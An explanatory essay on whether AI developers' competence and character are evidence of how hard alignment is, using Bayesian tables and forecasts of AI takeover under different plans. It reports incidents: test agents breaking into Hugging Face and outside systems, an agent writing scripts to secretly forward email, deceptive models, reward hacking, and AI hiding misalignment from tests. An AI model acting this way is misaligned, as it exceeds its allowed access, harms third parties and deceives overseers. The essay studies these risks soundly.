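# Whether the competence and character of AI developers are evidence of how hard alignment is

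## What "hard" means, and the two kinds of evidence

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. Nobody knows how hard it will be. Some researchers expect ordinary engineering to suffice, while others doubt that anyone can manage it in the time available. Both groups rely on the same evidence, most of which comes from a few companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. This evidence is hard to interpret because a company may fail to make its system behave as intended because the problem is hard, because the company handled it badly, or both.

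In July 2026, for example, AI agents that OpenAI was putting through a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source models and datasets. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* (2026), counted the break-in among "significant loss of control events" and asked how people could keep power forever over entities far more powerful than themselves. That question doesn't depend on who was running the test. In *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) objected to calling the agents "rogue" or "misaligned". They argue that investigators who study the model's behaviour instead of the design environment and management's decisions risk building the company's defence for it. The same event thus led Russell to conclude that alignment is hard and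 Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues to conclude that the developers were careless.

OpenAI's own public statement was closer to Russell's. In September 2026, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Admits Six More Instances of AI Models Acting Deceptively* (2026), the company wrote that the AI industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. A developer has an obvious reason to like this reading, since a failure shared by the whole industry is not one company's negligence. But saying so is also uncomfortable for a company whose business depends on scaling.

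### Difficulty, developers and risk

People often confuse the difficulty of alignment, the qualities of AI developers, and the risk of failure. Difficulty is how much skill, effort and time alignment would take, regardless of who attempts it. Developers' competence is how well they can do the technical and organisational work that alignment and safety require. Their character is their honesty, their caution and their readiness to keep commitments when that means giving something up. Outsiders can't see competence or character directly, so they infer them from conduct, meaning what a developer observably does. Risk is the probability that the people actually building AI fail at alignment with serious harm, and it depends on both the difficulty and the conduct.

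We can't infer how hard alignment is from an estimate of AI risk alone. Fortune (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. The risk could be that high because alignment is moderately hard and developers are rushing, or because it is very hard but developers have a fair chance of recognising the problem in time and backing away.

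Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its pessimism, ran into this confusion. In *A central AI alignment problem*, he wrote that many people assume he is pessimistic because he thinks alignment is extraordinarily difficult on a purely technical level, and he called that "flatly false". He was pessimistic largely because of where people put their effort, since almost nobody seemed to him to be working on the technical challenges he considers central.

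The slide also goes the other way, from good developers to an easy problem. A commenter under Hubinger's essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) thought alignment was on track to be solved, in good part because Anthropic was doing a great job, and called it "much easier than expected" because developers can fail many times and learn from each failure. Anthropic's work, if it is good, lowers the risk without making the problem easier. The number of failed attempts the world can survive is closer to a fact about the problem, though it too depends partly on whether developers stop and learn after a failure.

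### Carlsmith's two profiles

*Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, distinguishes the alignment problem from the people working on it. Carlsmith uses "problem profile" to mean the underlying technical facts that matter for alignment, which are uncertain but which nobody can change. His examples are which ways of training lead an AI to scheme against its developers by default, how much competitiveness a developer gives up by keeping an AI's reasoning legible to humans, and which errors in the training signal lead to which kinds of misalignment. On a harder profile, alignment problems arise more consistently, in a wider range of systems, and take more effort and resources to resolve.

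Carlsmith's "competence profile" is the range of problem profiles on which a civilisation would avoid failure, and this part is much more "up to us". Competence here belongs to the whole civilisation, not to one company, and has three main components: safety progress (the ability to develop new levels of capability safely), risk evaluation (the ability to track and forecast the danger) and capability restraint (the ability to hold back when safety requires it). The caution of individual developers falls under restraint, so Carlsmith's term covers both competence and character as defined above.

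His simple model of how the components fit together is useful for diagnosing failures. Each developer has a capability frontier, the most powerful system it has built or deployed, and a safety range, the most powerful system it could build or deploy safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range. A developer can exceed the range because it lacks the methods to widen it, misjudges its limit, or knowingly goes ahead anyway. From outside, all three failures may look like the same misbehaving system.

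The two profiles combine by simple arithmetic. Let *d* stand for a possible level of difficulty. Then

P(failure) = Σ P(*d*) × P(failure | *d*)

To get the probability of failure, we multiply the probability that each possible difficulty is the real one by the probability that people would fail if it were, then add up the products. Carlsmith instead calculates the chance of avoiding failure, which is one minus this total, by using P(success | *d*) as the second factor. The first factor expresses uncertainty about nature, while everything about developers belongs in the second.

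The second factor can be well below one even if alignment is very hard, because people can decline to build the dangerous system. In the first essay of the same series, Carlsmith uses the term "costly non-failure" for cases where people avoid losing control by giving up the main benefits of superintelligent AI (AI vastly better than any human expert at nearly every cognitive task). With enough restraint, the risk can be low even if nobody can solve the problem. The risk can also be high when the problem is easy, if the people working on it are sloppy enough.

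Carlsmith acknowledges that a single scale from easy to hard is a simplification. A strategy that works on one problem profile, such as investing heavily in interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), may help much less with another. So which of two profiles is harder could depend on which strategy a civilisation is good at.

### Olah's scale

The best-known picture of how hard alignment might be is a graph by Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic. Its horizontal axis runs from "trivial" through "steam engine", "Apollo" and "P versus NP" to "impossible". Apollo is the American programme that landed people on the Moon. P versus NP is an open question in mathematics, roughly whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. People can draw their beliefs as a curve over this axis, high where they think the true difficulty probably lies.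 In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger uses the graph to argue that the evidence has not yet ruled out the Apollo range.

The graph shows disagreement well, but it is flawed as a measurement, partly because the comparison is ambiguous. "As hard as the steam engine" could mean that alignment takes about as much total labour, or that it can be solved by the same trial and error, in which inventors built engines, saw some explode and added valves. The comparison could also be with either inventing a working engine or making one safe.

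The left half of the scale can be read as a measure of how much money and labour a problem needs, but the right half seems to be more about whether adding money and labour helps. Apollo was enormous, but a government could make progress by spending money and hiring staff. P versus NP has occupied far fewer people, and it sits further to the right because nobody knows how to turn extra labour into a proof. An "Apollo-sized" estimate also leaves open whether anybody will pay for a project that large. That is a question of conduct, so it belongs in the other factor of Carlsmith's calculation.

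The labels also leave undefined what counts as solving alignment. Carlsmith counts it as solved once people have built superintelligent agents, can safely draw on their main abilities, and have not lost control. He distinguishes this from stricter standards. "Safety at all scales" would require safe access to the most powerful agents that could ever exist. "Fully competitive safety" would require a developer to scale up safely while keeping pace with extremely incautious rivals. Under that last standard, reckless competitors make alignment harder by definition, so the measure of difficulty already depends partly on developers' character. Two people who put alignment at different points on Olah's axis may simply have different standards in mind.

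### Evidence about the problem and evidence about the people

Some evidence is almost entirely about the problem itself. Hubinger once gave a 5–10% chance that scaling up pre-training (the stage in which a model learns to predict text) would by itself cause catastrophic misalignment. By late 2025 he had lowered this to 1–5%, because models trained only to predict had remained predictors through a great deal of scaling. Other results pointed the opposite way, as models that learned to collect reward by exploiting flaws in their training tasks went on to misbehave more widely, though no one had trained them to. Findings like these are about how training works, so another laboratory that repeated the training should see much the same.

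Other evidence is almost entirely about the developer. When xAI released its model Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the omission "reckless", according to Fortune (2025). Marks worked for a competitor, but anyone could see that the report was missing. Any company that can train such a model can also write up its tests, so a missing report is almost no evidence of how hard alignment is.

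Incidents, meaning publicly known cases in which an AI system acted against its developer's intentions, provide evidence about both the developer and the difficulty of alignment. That same July, xAI investigated a batch of unwanted replies from Grok and traced them to particular lines in the chatbot's instructions, according to its account, reproduced in Willison (2025). One line told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Someone chose to write and deploy that line, so it is most naturally read as evidence about xAI. But another line asked Grok only to understand the tone and context of a post and reflect them in its reply. The fact that such an ordinary request could contribute to the unwanted replies is a small piece of evidence about how hard alignment is.

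Carelessness explains at most part of what went wrong in the 2026 security tests run by the Israeli firm Irregular. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all disclosed hacking incidents from tests that Irregular oversaw. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* (2026) reported that Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure. He said that his staff had not set up the isolation correctly, that the models had not subverted it, and that the fix took less than a day. He has published few technical details, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Even if he is entirely right, his explanation covers only containment, the security measures that keep a system inside its test environment whatever it tries to do. It does not explain why some of the models attacked real outside systems once they could reach them.

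Sometimes a developer cannot tell which kind of evidence it has. In November 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts, which it never ran, to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. OpenAI suspected this was a side effect of training its models to resist prompt injections (planted text that hijacks an AI's instructions) but was uncertain, Hindustan Times reported. If the suspicion is correct, a safety measure created a new safety problem, which we would expect to happen more often if alignment is hard. But it could also have happened because OpenAI did the training clumsily.

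### Four cases

We can use probability to divide a mixed piece of evidence between its possible causes. A prior is the probability someone assigns to a claim before seeing the evidence, and a posterior is the probability they assign afterwards. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) laid out scenarios for the difficulty of alignment, from optimistic to pessimistic. When a reader asked how likely the company thought each one was, Olah answered that the staff's views averaged out to something near "a uniform prior over possibilities", with little evidence so far to move them. A uniform prior spreads belief evenly, but the result depends on how one divides up the range of difficulty, and a scale without units can be divided in many ways.

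In the simplest version, alignment is either hard or easy, and the developer is either careful or careless, where "careful" means good conduct in general, including skill. Each of these has a 50% probability, and the developer's carefulness is independent of the difficulty, so each of the four combinations has a prior of 25%. We then assign each combination a probability of producing a serious incident over a fixed period. The figures are illustrative and not based on data.

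| Problem | Developer | Prior | Chance of a serious incident | Prior × chance | Posterior after an incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Careful | 25% | 5% | 1.25% | 2.4% |
| Easy | Careless | 25% | 50% | 12.5% | 24.4% |
| Hard | Careful | 25% | 60% | 15% | 29.3% |
| Hard | Careless | 25% | 90% | 22.5% | 43.9% |

The products in the fifth column add up to 51.25%, the overall chance of an incident. This total is half of 27.5% (the average for an easy problem) plus half of 75% (the average for a hard one). It is a small-scale version of Carlsmith's sum, with an incident in place of a final failure. Dividing each product by the total gives the last column.

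After one incident, the probability that the problem is hard rises from 50% to about 73%, and the probability that the developer is careless from 50% to about 68%. Both observers of the Hugging Face break-in were therefore justified in shifting their views as they did, and the single most likely case is that both are right. A period without an incident lowers the probability of "hard" to about 26% and of "careless" to about 31%.

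The two middle rows alone determine which observer learns more from an incident. In these rows, a careful developer with a hard problem has a 60% chance of an incident, and a careless developer with an easy problem has a 50% chance. If those two figures were swapped, the posteriors would swap too, with "careless" at 73% and "hard" at 68%. Anyone who is sure that an incident is mainly evidence of carelessness, or mainly evidence of a hard problem, has already assumed which of the two chances is higher.

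## The view that developers' conduct changes the risk but not the difficulty

Suppose that nothing has gone wrong yet, and we learn only that the developer is careless, perhaps from internal safety reviews published by a former employee. In the four-case table, this rules out both rows with a careful developer, leaving one row with an easy problem and one with a hard problem. Each had a prior of 25%, so each now has a probability of 50%. The probability that the problem is hard is therefore still 50%.

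The chance of an incident does change. It was about 51% before we knew what the developer was like. Learning that the developer is careless raises it to 70%, the average of 50% (for an easy problem) and 90% (for a hard one). Had we learned that the developer was careful, it would have dropped to 32.5%, and the probability of a hard problem would again have stayed at 50%. On this view, most news about AI developers should make us more or less worried without changing how hard we think alignment is.

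On this view, the difficulty of alignment doesn't depend on who is working on it. If a certain way of training leads an AI to deceive its developers, it will do so whether or not those developers write good safety reports. Carlsmith describes the problem profile as "set by Nature", and he compares AI development to an expedition into a dark cave. Toxic slime covers parts of the cave and releases poison gas when anything touches it. The explorers can melt the slime with a heat lamp (safety progress), look for it with a flashlight (risk evaluation) or stop walking (capability restraint). If we learn that their flashlight is weak, we should worry more about the explorers, but we have no reason to think the cave contains more slime.

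Bayes' rule gives the same result:

P(hard | careless) = P(hard) × P(careless | hard) / P(careless)

If developers are just as likely to be careless when the problem is hard as when it is easy, then P(careless | hard) equals P(careless). The two cancel in Bayes' theorem, so P(hard | careless) equals P(hard). This result assumes that difficulty and conduct are independent beforehand and that we don't yet know the outcome, because after a failure the developer's carelessness becomes a possible explanation for it.

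### When difficulty and conduct are linked

This view assumes that developers' conduct is independent of how hard alignment is, but the two could be correlated in either direction. For example, if test results that only developers see keep showing that alignment is going well, a sensible developer might relax, and outsiders might mistake this for carelessness. Suppose that 60% of developers would be careless if the problem were easy and 40% if it were hard. Learning that a developer is careless would then lower the probability that the problem is hard from 50% to 40%.

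But the link could also run the other way. Modern AI systems work without anyone fully understanding why, which may be part of why they are hard to align. Such a technology may also attract people who are comfortable building things they don't understand. If this effect were the stronger one and we swapped the two percentages, carelessness would raise the probability of a hard problem to 60%.

Nobody has measured either effect. The best reason to treat difficulty and conduct as roughly independent is that competition causes much of what looks like carelessness. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, the blogger Scott Alexander quotes Shakeel Hashim, the editor of the AI publication Transformer, who wrote that the leading companies expect AI to become very dangerous soon. According to Hashim, they also believe that a company which stopped alone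 would lose a lot and achieve almost nothing, because its competitors would build the dangerous system anyway. A company that reasons like this will cut corners whether alignment is easy or hard, so its conduct is a poor guide to how hard alignment is, even if its staff have a well-informed opinion on the question.

### Forecasting by plan

The AI Futures Project is a small American nonprofit known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI development goes badly wrong within a few years. In July 2026 it published a sequel, *AI 2040*, about what governments should do instead. The announcement calls the main proposal, Plan A, "a recommendation, not a prediction". The team also described several alternatives, sorted largely by how seriously companies and states take the danger and how they respond to it.

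Eli Lifland, one of the six authors, estimated how each plan would turn out if someone attempted it starting in early 2029. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) collects his estimates and the odds five of the authors gave of each plan happening. A misaligned takeover means AI systems with goals of their own end up in control.

| Plan | Response to the danger | Time from automated coding to AI capable of takeover | Chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover | Authors' odds of the plan happening |
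|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Countries agree to slow down and verify that the others comply | about 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| B | The US sabotages China's programme and spends the larger lead on safety | about 2–3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+ | The US buys time with domestic regulation and measures such as export controls | about 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
| C | The leading company spends some of its lead on safety | about 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
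| D | Developers race at nearly full speed, with at least 1% of resources on safety | about 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |

The comparison has no estimate for Plan S, an indefinite halt. Lifland said he was "very much not confident" in the precise numbers, but he was confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D.

The table expands the careful and careless rows of the four-case table into five levels of conduct. Moving from Plan D to Plan A cuts the risk of a misaligned takeover from 75% to 28%, even if the technical problem stays the same. The same uncertainty about difficulty can apply to every row, while the time and effort people put into the problem vary.

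More time is an important part of the improvement, but it can't be all of it. Plan C lasts only about five weeks longer than Plan D, yet its chance of avoiding takeover is 15 percentage points higher. Presumably most of that gain comes from how the leading company uses its time and staff. Plan C+ lasts roughly five months longer than Plan C, but its chance of avoiding takeover is only 5 points higher. These estimates are too rough for us to read much into any single gap, but they suggest that Lifland didn't base them on time alone.

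The phrase "if someone attempted it" also matters. The figures in the table are easiest to understand if we simply suppose that countries attempt Plan A, without having to suppose that they had a reason. Seeing a real attempt would be evidence about how hard alignment is. If the United States and China agreed to slow down in 2029, we would suspect that something had frightened them. If such an agreement had a 20% chance of happening when alignment is hard and a 5% chance when it is easy, seeing it would raise the probability that alignment is hard from 50% to 80%. Someone who used the table to work out the risk after a real agreement would therefore be too optimistic, unless they also accounted for what had caused the agreement.

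The views of Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, similarly imply that better conduct by developers would remove most of the risk without making alignment any easier. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), he says that alignment is probably solvable with enough time, but that on the current course "we are not going to solve these problems in time". He thinks AIs are more likely than not to turn on us under current conditions, but puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at only about 15%. That is lower than Lifland's 28%, though the two may not have been estimating the same outcome.

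Kokotajlo's reasons for wanting years instead of months are about the problem itself. A capable AI that ended up misaligned might realise this and hide it until hiding was no longer necessary, so developers can't rely on tests to reveal every serious fault. They may have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and redo a training run with a different design. Some safety measures will also take extra time or computing power. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could finish in a decade, but he thinks a few years might be enough with the help of a vast number of fast AI researchers, provided those AIs were aligned.

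Plan A deals with this uncertainty by making the schedule depend on the difficulty. If alignment is still unsolved when AI reaches the level of top human experts, the pause can continue. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander says that if aligned AIs told us they needed until 2100 to be sure superintelligence was safe, we should give them that long. Under Plan D, competition sets the date regardless of the difficulty. Good conduct therefore protects people most when the problem turns out to be harder than they expected, as long as they notice in time. Alexander also points out that although a delay reduces the risk from AI, other risks, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, add up in the meantime.

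None of these estimates is conditional on which company builds the first superintelligent system. It would be useful to ask forecasters for the risk if OpenAI builds it, and then for the risk if Anthropic or xAI does. The differences would be a rough measure of how much forecasters think one developer's conduct matters. But public forecasts of this kind are hard to find, and the comparison could also mix the developer's qualities with the difficulty of the problem. If a careful company builds the system first, that may be because caution was only a small disadvantage, which is more likely if alignment is easy.

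Alexander estimates that removing any single company would slow AI progress by less than 10%, because its researchers would go to other companies and its suppliers of computing power would find other customers. If he is right, learning that one developer is careless should raise our estimate of the risk much less than learning that the whole industry is.

### The open letter and the pause pledge

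In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of the leading AI companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately control the pace of automated AI development. According to Astral Codex Ten, the letter made Kokotajlo significantly more optimistic that the world would follow one of the better plans, so he raised his estimate of humanity's chance of survival by a single-digit number of percentage points.

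Lifland's figures can illustrate roughly how such an update works. Suppose the letter moves 10 percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A. The chance of avoiding a takeover rises by 10% × (72% − 25%), or 4.7 points. To gain between 1 and 9 points, Kokotajlo would have to move between about 2 and 19 points from Plan D to Plan A. His own numbers may well be different, but this kind of calculation changes only the probabilities of the plans and leaves fixed the 72% and 25%, which reflect beliefs about difficulty.

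The letter commits nobody to anything specific, but its supporters argue that it could still have this effect by helping companies out of the competitive trap that Hashim described. If every company would stop provided that the others did, and each knows this about the rest, then stopping is no longer a pointless sacrifice. Hashim saw the letter's main purpose as making that willingness known, at least among the American companies. Alexander adds that it gives think tanks an endorsement to show policymakers and shows employees that their executives will tolerate support for a slowdown. Nate Soares, in Alexander's paraphrase, considered the letter too little, too late. He and Kokotajlo could disagree about this even if they had identical views on how hard alignment is.

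But the letter may also be evidence about how hard alignment is. Chief scientists see results that their companies don't publish, and if those results persuaded some of them to sign, outsiders should become a little more confident that it is hard. That would cancel part of the gain in the estimated chance of survival. The effect is probably small, because the letter came soon after the Hugging Face break-in, which had given the signatories a reason for alarm that outsiders could already take into account.

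Anthropic's conduct got worse, for example, when it dropped its pledge to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards. The pledge was in earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safety measures the company will take as its models become more capable. The version that took effect in February 2026 removed the pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

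This change is evidence about Anthropic's character but hardly any evidence about the difficulty of alignment, because the new condition depends on how close competitors are, not on how well alignment is going. In the simple model, if the news raises the probability that the developer is careless from 50% to 60%, the chance of an incident rises from about 51% to 55%, but the probability that the problem is hard stays the same. If Anthropic had instead dropped the pledge because its research showed that a pause was unnecessary, outsiders who believed the research should have concluded that alignment was easier than they had thought.

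How much the broken pledge raises the risk depends on what a pause would have achieved. Alexander estimates that Anthropic stopping alone would have slowed the field only slightly, so the direct loss may be small. The indirect loss could be larger, because people now have less reason to rely on the policy's other promises or on similar ones from other companies. Five months later, five of Anthropic's seven co-founders signed the open letter, and the company endorsed it publicly. This is consistent with dropping the pledge if Anthropic is willing to slow down with its competitors but not alone. Someone using the AI Futures Project's plans therefore has reason to think it less likely that one company will hold back for safety's sake, as in Plan C, and somewhat more likely that companies will accept an agreement between governments.

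The same incident can also show a developer behaving well in one respect and badly in another. After the Hugging Face break-in, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company had paused training and that this was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally". Alexander gave OpenAI credit for the pause, which he expected to cut into its profits if Altman's account was accurate. But he trusted Altman less for having been caught off guard by something that writers on AI risk had predicted for years. In Carlsmith's terms, OpenAI had shown more restraint but poorer risk evaluation than expected. Both affect the chance that OpenAI will handle its next system safely, but they have little to do with how hard it is to make that system safe.

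### From bad conduct to a minimum risk

Some people who are alarmed by the developers' conduct go further and claim that this conduct alone is enough to put the risk of catastrophe at 25% or more. They argue that when people solved hard and dangerous problems in the past, they tested their plans exhaustively and prepared for unlikely failures. AI companies, they say, don't work like that. They spend far more on making AI capable than on making it safe, and they abandon commitments that become inconvenient. Those making this argument conclude that we can't be confident the companies will succeed, and that anyone who puts the risk well below 25% must be ignoring what the companies are doing.

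We can test this with the formula from Carlsmith's two profiles. Suppose careless developers have an 80% chance of catastrophic failure if alignment is hard and a 5% chance if it is easy. These figures are again only illustrative, and they refer to a final catastrophe, which is much worse than the incidents in the four-case table. If hard and easy are equally likely, the risk is 42.5%, and the argument seems to work. But if there is only a 10% chance that alignment is hard, the risk from the same developers is 12.5%. The risk reaches 25% when the chance that alignment is hard is about 27%.

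So the conclusion doesn't follow from developers' conduct alone. It would hold at every level of difficulty only if careless developers had at least a 25% chance of causing a catastrophe even when alignment is easy. That might be true if "easy" means the solution is simple but developers still have to apply it properly. That is much less plausible if "easy" means ordinary training produces well-behaved systems by default, because then even careless developers would usually succeed.

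Still, the argument is good against many of the people it is aimed at. Researchers disagree widely about how hard alignment is, and few of them could justify putting the probability that it is hard below 27%. Anyone who accepts a higher probability, and agrees that developers as careless as today's would probably fail at a hard problem, should accept a risk of at least 25%. One reasonable reply is that careless developers may become careful after a few frightening incidents, which would lower the 80%.

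A long list of bad conduct is also weaker evidence than it seems. Small safety budgets, abandoned pledges and lobbying against regulation may all come from the pressure to keep up with competitors. Once we know about that pressure and have seen some of its effects, we should expect to find the others. If we count each new example as independent evidence, we will be too confident that developers are careless in every respect.

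Lifland gives a 28% chance of takeover under Plan A, in which the world's leading powers cooperate, slow down and publish their research. If he is right, the risk would be above the 25% figure even with conduct far better than today's. Bad conduct would then explain the increase from 28% to 75% under Plan D, but the first 28 points would remain because alignment may be too hard even for people who take it seriously.

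### Bad conduct with a good outcome

Conversely, developers could behave badly and everything could still turn out well. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued in *Success without dignity* (2023) that this is quite possible. He imagined a future of "minimal dignity", in which the research fields and communities concerned with existential risk from misaligned AI hardly grow in size or influence and make no surprising breakthroughs. He thought humanity would still have a better than 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover.

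Karnofsky's optimism rests on uncertainty about the problem. He thought alignment might be easy, or not even a real problem, for AI at roughly human level, though it might also be "fiendishly hard". Much would depend on how accurately human feedback rewards the behaviour developers want, whether training more readily produces models that do what supervisors intend than models that scheme to get good ratings, and whether capable AI systems tend to form ambitious goals. If the answers were favourable, simple measures might be enough, such as training some AIs to look for dangerous behaviour in others. Companies that didn't care about extinction might still pay for such measures, for example to avoid lawsuits.

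Aligned AI at human level would not end the danger, since someone could still build a more powerful system or a less carefully built one. But Karnofsky suggested that aligned AIs would then greatly outnumber misaligned ones and could do safety research, help monitor other developers, or find and fix security flaws. He acknowledged that AI might pass human level too quickly for any of this to help, which he considered plausible but less than 50% likely.

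He expected the process to look like "a dumpster fire", with imperfect security, rules that companies can game, and reckless people inside even the best laboratories. In his view many successful projects look like this from close up, including the eradication of smallpox. He compared the situation to a bed net full of holes. The holes don't prove that the net won't help or that the person sleeping under it will get malaria, since that depends partly on how many mosquitoes there are. Similarly, learning that a company's safety work has gaps doesn't settle how much protection it gives.

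Karnofsky thought the burden of proof was on people who deny that luck could be enough, since they are in effect treating an AI takeover, "a pretty specific event", as certain. But a takeover could be very likely without being certain, and because his threshold is only 10%, his claim is compatible with a risk of nearly 90%. It counts against the view that bad conduct makes disaster nearly certain, but hardly against any other view.

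Some of the conditions he considered favourable have also changed since 2023. He was reassured that the best models of the time had learned almost everything by predicting text, with only a little reinforcement learning (training by reward) at the end. He guessed that developers would come to rely more on rewarding an AI for the outcome of a long task, which leaves more room for it to learn deception, and they now do. A commenter on *Success without dignity* raised a broader doubt about conduct, pointing out that social media companies made comparatively little effort to prevent the social harms their products might cause. That is a reason to expect a minimal-dignity future, but it doesn't show that such a future would end in takeover.

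Karnofsky concluded that effort is worth making because "we aren’t stuck at the bottom of the logistic success curve". A logistic curve is shaped like a stretched S. If we plot the chance of success against the quality of people's conduct, the curve is flat where conduct is so poor that a slight improvement makes no difference, steep in the middle, and flat again where success is nearly certain. The difficulty of alignment determines where the steep part lies. If the problem is very hard, today's developers might be so far to the left of it that a better safety team would hardly help, whereas if the problem is very easy, they might be safe already.

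So news about developers' conduct needn't change our estimate of how hard alignment is, but we need that estimate to know how much the news matters. We also need it to choose between plans. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, agreed with a critic that the case for Plan A only works if alignment is hard enough to require it and easy enough to solve before the agreement collapses. In the comments, a member of the AI 2040 team put the chance of the agreement dissolving or seriously weakening by 2040 at around 50%. If alignment needed only a few months of focused work, Plan C might be enough, and a treaty with China would be a burdensome precaution. If it needed fifty years, Plan A would probably collapse first, and the countries would go back to racing with the problem still unsolved.

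## The view that careless developers' failures say little about difficulty

After an AI system fails, its developer's carelessness should affect how hard we think alignment is, because carelessness is another possible explanation for the failure. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. DiResta writes in *We're all trying to find the guy who did this* that xAI said the change had bypassed its review process. A chatbot that follows its instructions perfectly will still misbehave if the wrong person can rewrite them. This failure could easily have happened even if alignment were easy, so it is only weak evidence that alignment is hard.

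The same argument applies whenever a developer skips a basic precaution. If skipping it would probably have caused a failure even on an easy problem, the failure is weak evidence that the problem is hard.

### Explaining away

This reasoning is called explaining away. Finding one sufficient cause of an event lowers the probability of another possible cause. *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning* (Henrion and Druzdzel, 1990, online 2013) credits the idea to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who described it in a 1988 book.

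In Henrion and Druzdzel's example, Harry starts to sneeze while visiting a new acquaintance. He may be getting a cold or reacting to a cat. In their model, the sneezing raises the probability of a cold from 8% to 52%. Harry then notices small paw prints on the furniture, which suggest a cat and make a cold less likely. When he hears a small dog barking in the next room, the dog may explain the prints, so a cat becomes less likely and a cold more likely again. The probability of a cold ends up at 44%. Most of the people Henrion and Druzdzel tested easily got the direction of each change right.

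An AI incident can result from a hard problem or a careless developer, and apparent signs of carelessness may have innocent explanations. For example, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the models involved ran "under reduced safeguards". A company can't find out how well a model hacks if the model refuses to try, so reduced safeguards are weaker evidence of carelessness in a hacking test than in a public product.

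In the four-case table, an incident raised the probability of a hard problem from 50% to 73%. If we then find out what the developer was like, only two of the four cases remain. They had equal priors, so we need only compare their chances of an incident, which were 90% (hard) and 50% (easy) for a careless developer, and 60% and 5% for a careful one:

P(hard | incident, careless) = 90 / (90 + 50) = 64%

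P(hard | incident, careful) = 60 / (60 + 5) = 92%

Learning that the developer was careless lowers the probability of a hard problem from 73% to 64%, while learning that it was careful raises it to 92%. The drop is smaller because the incident had already raised the probability of carelessness from 50% to 68%. If a report raised the probability of carelessness only to 80%, the probability of a hard problem would fall to 70%. Someone who had already assumed that the developer was careless should put the probability of a hard problem at 64%, and a report confirming the carelessness gives them no reason to lower it.

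The failure is still some evidence of a hard problem even when we know the developer was careless, because it raises the probability of one from 50% to 64%. A careless developer is 1.8 times as likely to have an incident with a hard problem as with an easy one (90% against 50%). Such failures would be almost no evidence only if careless developers nearly always failed on easy problems as well. If their chance of an incident on an easy problem were 80%, an incident would raise the probability of a hard problem only to 53%.

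Three incidents at a developer known to be careless would raise the probability that alignment is hard to 85%, provided that each had a separate cause. If the same unrepaired weakness led to all three, they count for little more than one. PolitiFact described three Grok failures in the first seven months of 2025 and attributed them to the chatbot's training material and instructions. In February, someone manipulated Grok's answers about people who spread misinformation so that it wouldn't name Elon Musk, who owns its developer, xAI. Grok gave the "white genocide" replies in May and praised Hitler in July. If poor control over Grok's instructions explains most of this, the failures are much stronger evidence about xAI than about the difficulty of alignment.

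### Why the danger rises as the problem looks easier

It is easy to miss that the same news makes this developer look more dangerous. After one incident, its chance of having another over a period of the same length is 69%. This is the sum that gave 51% before the incident, with the four cases' updated probabilities in place of their priors. Once we learn that the developer is careless, the chance rises to 76%:

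64% × 90% + 36% × 50% = 76%

The probability that the problem is hard has meanwhile fallen from 73% to 64%. Someone who says "they were just careless" may be right that alignment is easier than the incident suggested, but should be more worried about what this developer does next. The calculation assumes that the developer carries on as before. If the developer fixes its procedures, its future risk may fall a lot.

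Learning that a developer that had an incident was careless can lower the estimated risk at other developers. Suppose we know nothing about a second developer, and its carefulness is unrelated to the first's. After the first developer's incident, the second has a 62% chance of one, because alignment now looks harder for everybody. Learning that the first developer was careless lowers this to 58%. But if competition makes the whole industry careless, evidence of carelessness at one company is also evidence of it at the others, and their estimated risk may rise too.

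### When careless developers succeed

Success, unlike failure, is stronger evidence about difficulty when the developer is careless. A period without an incident lowers the probability that alignment is hard from 50% to 26%. Learning that the developer was careless lowers it further, from 26% to 17%, while learning that the developer was careful raises it from 26% to 30%.

| What we know about the developer | P(hard) before any outcome | P(hard) after an incident | P(hard) after no incident |
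|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 73% | 26% |
| Careless | 50% | 64% | 17% |
| Careful | 50% | 92% | 30% |

We learn most about how hard alignment is from surprising outcomes. A careful developer's failure is 12 times as likely if the problem is hard as if it is easy, and a careless developer's success is 5 times as likely if it is easy as if it is hard. We learn less when careful developers succeed or careless developers fail, because we would have roughly expected those outcomes anyway.

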